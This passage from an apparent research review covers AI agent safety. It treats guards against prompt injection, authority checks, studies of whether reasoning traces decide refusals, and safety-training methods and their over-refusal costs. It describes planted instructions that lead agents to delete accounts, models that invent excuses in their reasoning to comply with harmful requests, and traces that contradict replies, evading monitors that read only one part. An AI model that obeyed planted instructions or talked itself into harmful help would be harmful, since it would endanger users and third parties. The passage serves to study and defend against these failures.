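| Measure | MOSAIC | ToolSafe |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (0 to 1) | 0.31 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.06 |
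| AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused (%) | 0 / 92 | 63 / 94 |
| Direct injections that worked (%) | 76 / 21 | 82 / 7 |
| Indirect injections that worked (%) | 67 / 27 | 80 / 6 |

The two methods scored similarly on AgentHarm. ToolSafe did much better on the injection benchmark, but its guard had been trained on three of that benchmark's ten scenarios, while the MOSAIC version of GPT-4o used only a prompt, with no training. The undefended agents also differed, since the one in the MOSAIC paper had no refusal tool. These results can't show whether an agent's own check is better than a separate guard's.

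### Can the input show what the user has authorised?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training a model to judge actions can't make agents safe. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from the text. But whether deleting a record is harmful depends on what the user has authorised. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted, the action is acceptable only when

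auth(a) ⊆ A,

which means that everything the action does falls within what the user allowed. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from someone who planted it. Li and Zhao claim that neither fact is in the text the model reads, so training can teach only surface features that tend to accompany unauthorised actions.

Part of this argument is certainly right. If two users send identical text but have granted different authority, a check that sees only the text must treat them alike. Suppose the user has authorised the action in a share p of such cases. A check that must either allow or block will be wrong at least

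min(p, 1 − p)

of the time. If 70% of people who write "clean up old branches" want the agent to delete them from the server, the best possible check is wrong in 30% of cases.

The user's messages contain evidence of what the user authorised, so the claim that authority is entirely absent from the input is too strong. Anthropic's guard for Claude Code, its programming agent, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the guard blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

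This evidence is sometimes hard to interpret. The guard missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might count "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's history. The sample is small, but it supports a weaker version of Li and Zhao's claim, that authority is the hardest part of the judgement.

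One of the paper's examples also weakens the stronger version of the claim. A planted instruction told an agent to delete a user's account as part of a test. The original model refused, while a version trained to resist injections carried out 78% of such attacks. This is good evidence that a poor defence can make an agent less safe. But the original model read the same text, so the text must have contained enough information for a model to refuse.

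Their concern about surface features may apply to ToolSafe's results. Injections in Agent Security Bench follow a fixed template, and some of the tools in them have revealing names, such as "DiagnosisDataLeak". A guard could do well by recognising these features without taking into account what the user authorised.

### Supplying the missing permissions

Developers can add information about permissions to the guard's input. Anthropic lets organisations give the guard a list of the code repositories and web domains they trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes further additions, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the guard with synthetic examples. The guard's miss rate on those examples and a separate set fell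 from 12% to 7%.

Ordinary software can also enforce permissions, which is what Li and Zhao recommend. They want agents to follow the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. In Claude Code, Anthropic applies users' rules on forbidden actions before the guard sees a call, so a mistaken verdict can't override them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes deriving temporary permissions E from each request and combining them with a fixed policy P:

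allowed actions = E ∩ P.

An action must be in both sets, so misreading a request can never give the agent more access than the fixed policy allows.

Even when software does the enforcement, someone still has to decide what belongs in E and P. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader access than the user intended. *AIRGuard* (2026), which proposes checking authority before each action, notes that coarse policies can block legitimate work. Li and Zhao themselves say that how to specify authority for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem.

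They also suggest that outside enforcement is a reason to remove safety defences from the model itself. That seems unwise, because a user can have the authority to do something harmful. One AgentHarm task asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The user may be entitled to post from the account, so a permission check could allow the call. A safety assessment can recognise that the content is harmful.

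When authority is unclear, the agent can ask the user, as in the branch example. This avoids the minimum error rate above, because allowing and blocking are no longer the only options. But people stop paying attention if an agent asks too often, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their usual prompts. They rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the guard blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is a good reason to save questions for actions whose authorisation is in doubt.

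## Experiments on whether the written reasoning decides the reply

A written safety assessment can't make a reply safer if the model has already decided whether to refuse before writing it. Two studies tested whether this happens in open reasoning models, and they seem to disagree. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, conclude that the reasoning trace helps cause the decision, while Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, conclude that it mostly continues a decision the model has already made.

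### Several traces for one request

A model usually writes a different trace each time it receives the same request. If it decides whether to comply before the trace begins, all its traces should lead to the same mix of refusals and compliance. If the trace affects the decision, some traces should lead to refusals and others to compliance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus another 500 borderline ones. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five replies from each trace. A judge model then scored the 25 replies without seeing the traces:

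score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

The refusal rating is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The overall score is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a detailed, convincing answer.

The researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation among replies from the same trace. For example, if one trace always leads to a refusal and another to full compliance, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all replies and 0 within each trace.

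| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all replies to a prompt | Standard deviation, replies from the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once gpt-oss-20b had written its trace, the outcome hardly varied, and it didn't vary much between traces either. An average of 0.045 would result if 9% of prompts split evenly between refusal and full compliance and each of the others always had the same outcome.

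For the three smaller models, these averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because five replies can easily agree by luck. If the trace had no influence and one of the 25 replies complied, the standard deviation across all 25 would be 0.20. Within traces, it would be 0.40 for the trace with the complying reply and 0 for the other four, for an average of 0.08. Fixing the trace would then seem to remove 59% of the variation even though it had no effect. The drops for the three smaller models were below that, at 38% to 49%. The drop for gpt-oss-20b was 93%, which is too large to explain this way.

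Individual prompts provide better evidence. For a request about committing identity theft, the distilled Llama model produced five traces, and the researchers sampled five replies from each. Three traces led to a refusal every time, and the other two led to full compliance every time. If each reply were a coin flip independent of the trace, the five replies would agree within every trace for only about one prompt in a million. At least 32 prompts showed this pattern in each of the two models studied further, the distilled Llama model and gpt-oss-20b.

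The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, so it scored its own replies. A consistent bias in its scores wouldn't create differences between traces, though.

### Where in the trace the decision forms

For those prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. From each point, the model finished the trace and replied ten times. With the distilled Llama model, the ten replies usually agreed with each other after the first few sentences, and often after the first. With gpt-oss-20b, agreement grew gradually over the whole trace.

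The researchers tested the opening sentence directly by taking openings from the Llama model's own traces and having the model continue each one 15 times. On the identity theft prompt, five openings with similar meanings had average scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98. Across the six prompts they published, every opening that described someone as asking for the harmful content scored 0.07 or less. Openings in which the model took up the task as its own usually scored much higher, up to 0.99.

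The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen-7B model, perhaps because both models learned from R1's traces. This result also supports the suspicion that R1's restatements of the problem made AltTrain's models more likely to comply.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, whereas the distilled model only learned to imitate R1's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation without using it much. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and in much of their other training.

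### Predicting the outcome before the trace

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and several thousand harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Four guard models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

The researchers trained a probe to predict that vote from the model's activations at the first token of the trace. The probe's AUROC (area under the ROC curve) was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a prompt the model later refused above one it later answered. For yes-or-no predictions, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers, was 76% to 88%.

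The first word was almost useless for prediction, so the information is in the activations. Similar probes on the prompt worked poorly until near its end, where their accuracy rose sharply. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the last token of the prompt cluster by whether the model will refuse.

They also measured how well the activations separated refusals from answers at each position t in the trace:

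J(t) = ‖average for refusals − average for answers‖² / variation within the two groups.

This measure was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again at the end in these four models and five others. The early peak supports the idea that a leaning exists before any visible reasoning. The leaning may persist through the fall, because activations in the middle of a trace also reflect whatever the model is discussing, which may increase the variation within each group.

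### How settled the reply is after part of a trace

Ri and colleagues then sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each of these prefixes, they generated eight replies. If q is the share of those replies that are refusals, the *continuation variance* is the average over prefixes of

4q(1 − q).

The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which occurs when q is 0.5. At q = 0.95, the result is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19.

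If each reply were a fair coin flip, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips often don't split evenly. A 4–4 split gives 1, a 5–3 split 0.94, a 6–2 split 0.75, a 7–1 split 0.44 and eight identical results 0. The average weights these values by how often they occur. For n flips, it is 1 − 1/n.

For all four models, the value was below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further as the prefix grew. The researchers conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the direction set by the beginning.

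That conclusion goes further than the measure allows, because it only compares replies from the same prefix. Suppose half of a model's traces always lead to a refusal and the other half never do. Then q is either 1 or 0 for every trace, and the continuation variance is 0, even though the choice of trace completely determines the outcome. If q̄ is the average refusal rate for a prompt, its total variation divides into two parts:

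4q̄(1 − q̄) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q between traces.

Ri and colleagues measured how much replies vary when they come from the same reasoning trace. The trace's influence shows in how replies differ from one trace to another, which Yamaguchi and colleagues tried to measure. Both studies found little variation among replies from one complete trace.

Continuation variance also can't detect a switch between refusing and complying. If a model would refuse every time after 20% of the trace and comply every time after 80%, the variance would be 0 at both points.

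### Turning thinking on and changing course

A more direct test compares each model's replies with thinking switched on and off. Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies per prompt in each setting and recorded the more common outcome. This outcome was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

The changes didn't clearly improve safety. Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 comply more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, and it made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both. Forcing the models to continue past the natural end of their traces changed little. Guan and colleagues, however, found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better when it could reason for longer, with little change in over-refusal. OpenAI trained both o1 and gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, so the training method alone doesn't explain the difference.

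Ri and colleagues also looked for deliberation in the text itself. They had three frontier models label each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched from one side to the other at least once. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace off before the switch and again after it, and generated 100 replies from each point. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused.

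There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- About three-quarters of the switches occurred when at least 95% of the replies already agreed. Something had settled the outcome by then, but it could have been an earlier part of the trace.
- With 100 replies on each side, a shift from an even split has to be about 14 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would miss many smaller effects.
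- All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. Some of the apparent switches may be labelling mistakes, which would naturally have no effect on the reply.

When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the replies in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time. So the models sometimes change course in their written reasoning and reply accordingly, but this seems rare.

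### How both results can be true

The two studies are compatible if models settle on a reply early for most prompts and while writing the trace for the others. A probe can do well even when the trace matters for a large minority of prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts and always answers another 30. On the remaining 40, its reply depends entirely on the trace, and half the traces lead to a refusal. A probe that classifies the 60 settled prompts correctly and gives the others a middling score would have an AUROC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues found.

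The real share of such prompts is probably smaller for the two models that appear in both studies. The standard deviations in the table above would result if 9% of prompts for gpt-oss-20b and 21% for Qwen3-8B split evenly. But these percentages are only rough equivalents, and the studies used different prompts.

The written reasoning may affect the reply even when the outcome is predictable. A leaning in the activations makes some opening sentences more likely than others, and those sentences then influence the rest. Prediction alone can't distinguish a trace that works this way from one that has no effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a better test, which is to insert text into the trace and see whether the answer changes.

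Changing the opening of the trace changed the outcome in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. Yang, Yu and colleagues greatly reduced harmful compliance by making traces begin with the word "Safety". In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that activations and the written trace jointly determine refusal, though they tested only one distilled 8B model on 100 prompts.

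The main experiments in both studies used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models. Both studies also examined free-form traces, which may never contain a clear verdict. A dedicated assessment field could influence the reply more than a passing remark in a long trace, because the model writes it at a fixed place and is trained or prompted to follow it. When Ma and colleagues replaced the decision line in their format, untrained models became safe or unsafe according to the label.

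### Retesting methods that add safety reasoning

If models make little use of free-form reasoning about safety, training them to write more of it may not help much. Ri and colleagues tested nine methods on their four models. Three of the methods work without further training:

- **PSR** asks the model every 32 tokens whether its text so far is harmful, and has it rewrite the last part if the answer is yes.
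- **SafeRemind** inserts a reminder to consider possible harm when the model's choice of next token suddenly becomes more certain.
- **SafePath-ZS** starts the trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first."

The other six change the model's parameters. One is STAR-1, the rival to AltTrain. SafeKey extends STAR-1 with a training signal for the sentence where a trace turns towards a safe answer. R1-ACT, the predecessor of AltTrain, inserts a harmfulness assessment. ThinkSafe trains a model on safe traces that the model itself generated. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request, and STAIR trains a model to prefer safer chains of reasoning.

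The table shows results for three of the models. Each cell gives harmful compliance first and over-refusal second, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath-ZS | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
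| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No method reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any of the four models. On Olmo, for instance, RAPO cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%.

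R1-ACT, the most relevant method here, had poor results. It made Qwen3-8B comply with fewer harmful prompts but refuse about six times as many harmless ones. The other three models complied with more harmful prompts after the training, and all four refused more harmless ones. After R1-ACT, gpt-oss-20b refused 46.7% of harmless prompts and 45.4% of harmful ones, so whether it refused no longer depended on whether the prompt was harmful.

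This isn't a direct test of AltTrain, which also trains on benign examples and did much better in its developers' own tests. R1-ACT's 959 training examples were all harmful. They also used R1's style of reasoning, which may have disrupted the safety training that gpt-oss-20b already had. STAR-1 and SafeKey made that model much less safe too, while ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own reasoning traces, made it slightly safer.

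It is also unclear whether R1-ACT's assessments were wrong or the models' replies did not follow them. Ri and colleagues left R1-ACT out of their analysis of the trained models' traces because it had failed as a defence. For the three methods that need no training, they found fewer changes of stance in almost every comparison, and describe this as suppressing deliberation. That description may be too negative, because a model that assesses a request correctly at the start does not need to change its stance.

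The measured rate of harmful compliance depends heavily on the scoring method. On WildJailbreak prompts, untreated Qwen3-8B complied 85.7% of the time in Ri and colleagues' study but only 39.8% of the time in Yang, Yu and colleagues' experiments. Ri and colleagues counted a reply as compliance unless the guards voted that it was a refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues used a guard model to judge whether the reply was unsafe, so a harmless answer to a disguised request would not count against the model. Methods that teach a model to give safe, partial help would therefore look worse in Ri and colleagues' results.

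### What SafePath's first results left out

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to write the fixed opening sentence when a prompt is harmful, without training the rest of the trace. They reported that this reduced harmful replies from a distilled 8B model by 90.0%, while its reasoning scores mostly stayed close to the original. The model sometimes repeated the sentence later in its trace. It wrote the sentence 0.22 times per mathematics problem on average, 1.71 times per plain harmful request and more than eight times per prompt in one kind of jailbreak.

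Their main comparison didn't include over-refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues later measured it for SafePath and STAR-1. Each cell lists the results for the untreated model, SafePath and STAR-1, in that order.

| Model | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 8B | 50.8 / 0.8 / 7.8 | 5.2 / 74.8 / 25.2 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 52.7 / 17.6 / 15.1 | 13.2 / 54.8 / 41.6 |
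| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 / 14.7 / 5.5 | 1.6 / 9.2 / 44.8 |

These results confirm that SafePath makes harmful replies much rarer, but it also leads the distilled 8B model to refuse three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Over-refusal is a much smaller problem for Qwen3-8B. Yang, Yu and colleagues were comparing these methods with one of their own, but Fu and colleagues also found that both methods greatly increased over-refusal.

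### Refusing more often or judging better

A method that lowers harmful compliance and raises over-refusal may only have made the model more willing to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated this from better judgement. They used d′, the measure that Gondil applied to predicted refusals, together with a second measure:

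c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z is the same conversion as in d′. A higher d′ means the model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The researchers tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Some told the model to answer directly, some to refuse unsafe requests, and others to ask for clarification or rely on evidence. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version that also told the model what to do when unsure.

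All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts (average c 0.30) than with the answering prompts (0.55). The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. Average d′ was slightly lower with prompts that emphasised evidence (2.25) or clarification (2.28) than with those that told the model to answer directly (2.46), so asking a model to be careful didn't make its refusals more accurate.

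Clearer instructions also mainly changed the threshold. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed ones, while d′ stayed almost the same (2.36 and 2.41). At these averages, a model would refuse roughly 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones with vague prompts, and 80% and 6% with the most detailed prompts.

The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. A human rater agreed with the automatic labels on 69% of 105 replies from these models. The measures also count only refusals, so they miss cases where a model recognises harm and offers a safe alternative.

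The same calculation shows that some of the methods Ri and colleagues retested did more than move the threshold. For Qwen3-8B, d′ was 0.43 without a defence, 0.13 with R1-ACT and 0.78 with RAPO. These values are low partly because the researchers chose difficult prompts. R1-ACT made the model worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, while RAPO made it better, even though it also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. RAPO's improvement didn't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, which refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones after the same training.

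Ri and colleagues did not retest Cao and colleagues' Answer-Then-Check, which reduced both kinds of mistake in its developers' own tests.

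## When the assessment and the reply contradict each other

A model can conclude in its reasoning trace that it should refuse and then help anyway, as the prompted model did when it called a sexist email unethical but still wrote it. It can also work out how to do something harmful and then refuse. The table shows who is at risk in each case and who would notice.

| | Safe reasoning, unsafe reply | Unsafe reasoning, safe reply |
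|---|---|---|
| Who can be harmed | The user, or people the user harms with the reply | People harmed by someone who reads the trace |
| What the user sees | Harmful help | A refusal, plus the harmful text if the trace is visible |
| A monitor that reads only replies | Can catch it | Misses it |
| A monitor that reads only traces | Misses it | Raises an alarm |

The first kind of contradiction may go unnoticed unless something checks the replies, because a user who wanted the harmful reply is unlikely to report it. The danger of the second kind depends on who can read the trace, as it does with the hidden drafts in Answer-Then-Check.

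### Measuring how often they disagree

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the trace and the reply get different safety verdicts. A judge model first looks in the trace for a "safety-aware" sentence, which must recognise the harmful intent and use that to refuse, stop or suggest something safer. A guard model then judges the whole trace. The trace counts as safe if it contains a safety-aware sentence or if the guard finds it safe. The same guard judges the reply, and the mismatch rate is the share of harmful requests on which the verdicts for the trace and the reply differ.

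The table shows the results on StrongReject and on 500 harmful requests from SafeChain. "DS" marks models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Each cell gives the percentage in ordinary use, then under adversarial pressure.

| Model | Traces with a safety-aware sentence, StrongReject | Safe replies, StrongReject | Mismatch, StrongReject | Mismatch, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 / 97.8 | 100 / 98.7 | 0.00 / 1.60 | 5.80 / 10.80 |
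| DS-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 / 53.4 | 99.4 / 87.9 | 2.56 / 33.23 | 15.00 / 34.40 |
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1 / 52.1 | 99.4 / 97.4 | 5.75 / 37.38 | 20.80 / 31.20 |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 49.8 / 39.3 | 53.0 / 50.2 | 23.64 / 28.75 | 22.40 / 26.20 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 65.8 / 32.9 | 61.0 / 53.7 | 26.20 / 25.56 | 20.20 / 22.00 |

Pressure raised the rate in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is DS-Qwen2-14B on StrongReject, where it fell slightly.

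The rate combines both kinds of mismatch, but the other columns put limits on each. Let u be the share of requests with a safe trace and an unsafe reply, and v the share with an unsafe trace and a safe reply. Then

u + v = mismatch rate, and u − v = safe traces − safe replies.

Every trace with a safety-aware sentence counts as safe, so

u ≥ ½ (mismatch rate + traces with a safety-aware sentence − safe replies).

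For DS-Qwen2-14B in ordinary use on StrongReject, this gives ½ (26.2 + 65.8 − 61.0) = 15.5%. At least 59% of its mismatches were therefore harmful replies after a trace that counted as safe. For Gemma4-8B under pressure, only 2.6% of all replies were unsafe, so nearly all of its 37.4% mismatch rate must come from unsafe traces followed by safe replies. Gemma4-8B's mismatch rate is higher, but DS-Qwen2-14B's mismatches are more dangerous for users. Zhou and colleagues describe unsafe reasoning with a safe reply as the more common kind of mismatch, which isn't true of DS-Qwen2-14B here.

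The definition of a safe trace also affects which replies count as mismatches. One safety-aware sentence is enough to make a trace safe, so a trace that decides to refuse and later argues for complying still counts as safe. A harmful reply then counts as a mismatch, even though it follows from the end of the trace. But a trace that calls a request unethical and never uses this as a reason to refuse has no safety-aware sentence. If the guard judges that trace unsafe, a harmful reply counts as a match.

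Judging errors can also create apparent mismatches. If traces and replies always agreed, but each verdict was independently wrong 5% of the time, the measured mismatch rate would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

Zhou and colleagues call this measure the "deceptive safety alignment rate", but it only compares two verdicts and does not test whether a model intends to mislead anyone.

The researchers suspect that mismatches arise because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the reply. As evidence, they compared three models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found that the two groups were easier to tell apart just before the reply than just before the trace. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model normally has its whole trace as input when it starts the reply, which could separate the groups whatever its training. Two of the three models also learned mainly by imitating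 R1's traces rather than through reinforcement learning. The third, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern but had the fewest mismatches.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2025) give a more specific explanation in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They studied chat models that developers had trained further on harmless problems in mathematics, science or programming. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, while the versions trained to reason complied with roughly 60% to 95%.

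In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, the trace contained a sentence in which the model made up an excuse for helping. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other traces, the model assumed that the request was hypothetical or that the user was writing fiction. The users had not said any of this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble the ones people write in jailbreaks.

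The models had usually recognised the harm. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked them directly whether the requests in StrongREJECT were safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The excuses also didn't come straight from the training data. The researchers searched the 1,000 examples used to train one model, s1.1, and found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

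To test what such a sentence does, they took 102 cases from s1.1-7B and regenerated the excusing sentence until a judge model no longer classed it as an excuse, keeping everything before it the same. They then measured how far each version moved the model's activations along two directions, one associated with complying and the other with seeing a request as harmful.

| Sentence | Change in compliance signal | Change in harmfulness signal |
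|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is good evidence that the excuse itself changes the model's internal state, but it doesn't measure the effect on the reply. A second experiment provides some evidence of that effect. After an excuse, the model went on to give at least an outline of the harmful plan about 90% of the time. When the researchers pushed its activations back towards seeing the request as harmful, it refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals.

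The explanation fits In and colleagues' view that reasoning models treat a harmful request as another problem to solve, but it covers only some failures. Yong and Bach themselves found no excuse in the trace for at least 40% of each model's harmful replies.

To fix this, they retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model, adding just 50 randomly chosen examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The new model refused more than 95% of the requests in their safety tests, and its reasoning ability stayed about the same. But about 37% of its safe replies still followed a trace that contained an excuse. The training had mostly taught the model to refuse despite its excuses, so it often argued for complying in the trace and then refused.

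### Recognising the risk and answering with a warning

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, use the term self-jailbreak more broadly, for any case where a model recognises a risk and still gives an unsafe reply. They tested models on 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak. A guard model judged whether each reply was safe, and another model checked whether the trace had identified the risk. The trace had identified the risk for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe replies.

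They sorted these cases into three groups. In the first, the model reinterprets the request as harmless, much as in Yong and Bach's examples. In the second, it decides that a warning will make the answer acceptable. In the third, it gets lost in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt.

| Model | Reinterprets the request (%) | Answers with a warning (%) | Faulty logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
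| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9 | 57.0 | 2.1 |
| Distilled R1, Llama-70B | 39.2 | 58.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9 | 57.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9 | 59.0 | 4.2 |

The warnings help explain why Mao and colleagues find self-jailbreaking so much more often than Yong and Bach, who count only traces in which the model talks itself out of following its safety rules. The two studies also used different requests, and many of those in WildJailbreak already include a harmless-sounding story.

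A warning is sometimes the right response, as in JudiAct's *warn* category, but it does little when the rest of the reply contains usable instructions. Models that respond this way have already detected the danger, so more training in detecting harm would not help them much, and they need a better rule for what to do next.

Mao and colleagues therefore tried to correct only the faulty part of each trace. They divide a trace into recognising the risk, analysing it and choosing a response. One version of their method keeps the first part and rewrites the other two. The other version keeps the whole trace and adds a self-check at the end that finds the mistake and leads to a safe reply. In this second version, the training error covers only the self-check and the reply:

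error = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎), summed over tokens t in the self-check and the reply.

The model reads the faulty reasoning as context but is not trained to write it. Qi and colleagues taught recovery in a similar way, using examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal.

For Qwen3-32B, average harmful compliance over five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1% with the rewritten traces and to 9.9% with the self-check. Average accuracy in mathematics, science and programming fell from 85.8% to 84.9% and 83.6%, respectively. SafeKey reached 9.6% harmful compliance but lowered accuracy to 75.0%. The main comparison doesn't include over-refusal, and the researchers built their training set from harmful requests, so some of the improvement in safety may come from the model refusing more readily.

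### The refusal cliff

Anyone who reads the trace can see an excuse or a warning in it, but the drop in the refusal signal that *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found in poorly aligned reasoning models may leave no sign in the text. Before the drop, the probe's estimate of how likely the model is to refuse rises as the model reads and reasons about a harmful request, then levels off at about the same height as in well-aligned models. The drop comes at the last few tokens before the reply, which are mostly a fixed marker that ends the trace, so they contain no argument for complying.

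The researchers measured how the output of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, affected the probe's estimate at the drop. A small number of heads strongly lowered the estimate. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful compliance to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

However, the probe may detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because it was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. A high estimate during the trace might then mean only that the model is discussing something dangerous. The experiment with attention heads is better evidence because it changed the replies as well as the probe's estimate.

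They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples, picking those with the largest drops. If the estimate is 0.8 when it levels off and 0.2 just before the reply, the drop is 0.6. The table compares 700 of these examples with the full set of about 40,000. Each cell gives harmful compliance for the distilled 8B model first and the 7B model second.

| Training | JailbreakBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) |
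|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| Full set | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |

The small set provides most of the benefit, although the full set is safer on every test. It's unclear how much the selection matters, because the main comparison doesn't include a random set of 700. Yong and Bach's results with 50 random examples suggest that a small set can work well without careful selection.

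### Unsafe, leak and escape

The studies of self-jailbreaking start from harmful replies and look back at the traces. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, instead scored both parts for harmful content. They gave 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. Two judge models rated every trace and reply from 1 to 5 on 20 principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. A part counts as harmful if its highest score is at least 4, which gives three patterns of failure:

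- **Unsafe:** both the trace and the reply are harmful.
- **Leak:** the trace is harmful but the reply is not.
- **Escape:** the reply is harmful but the trace is not.

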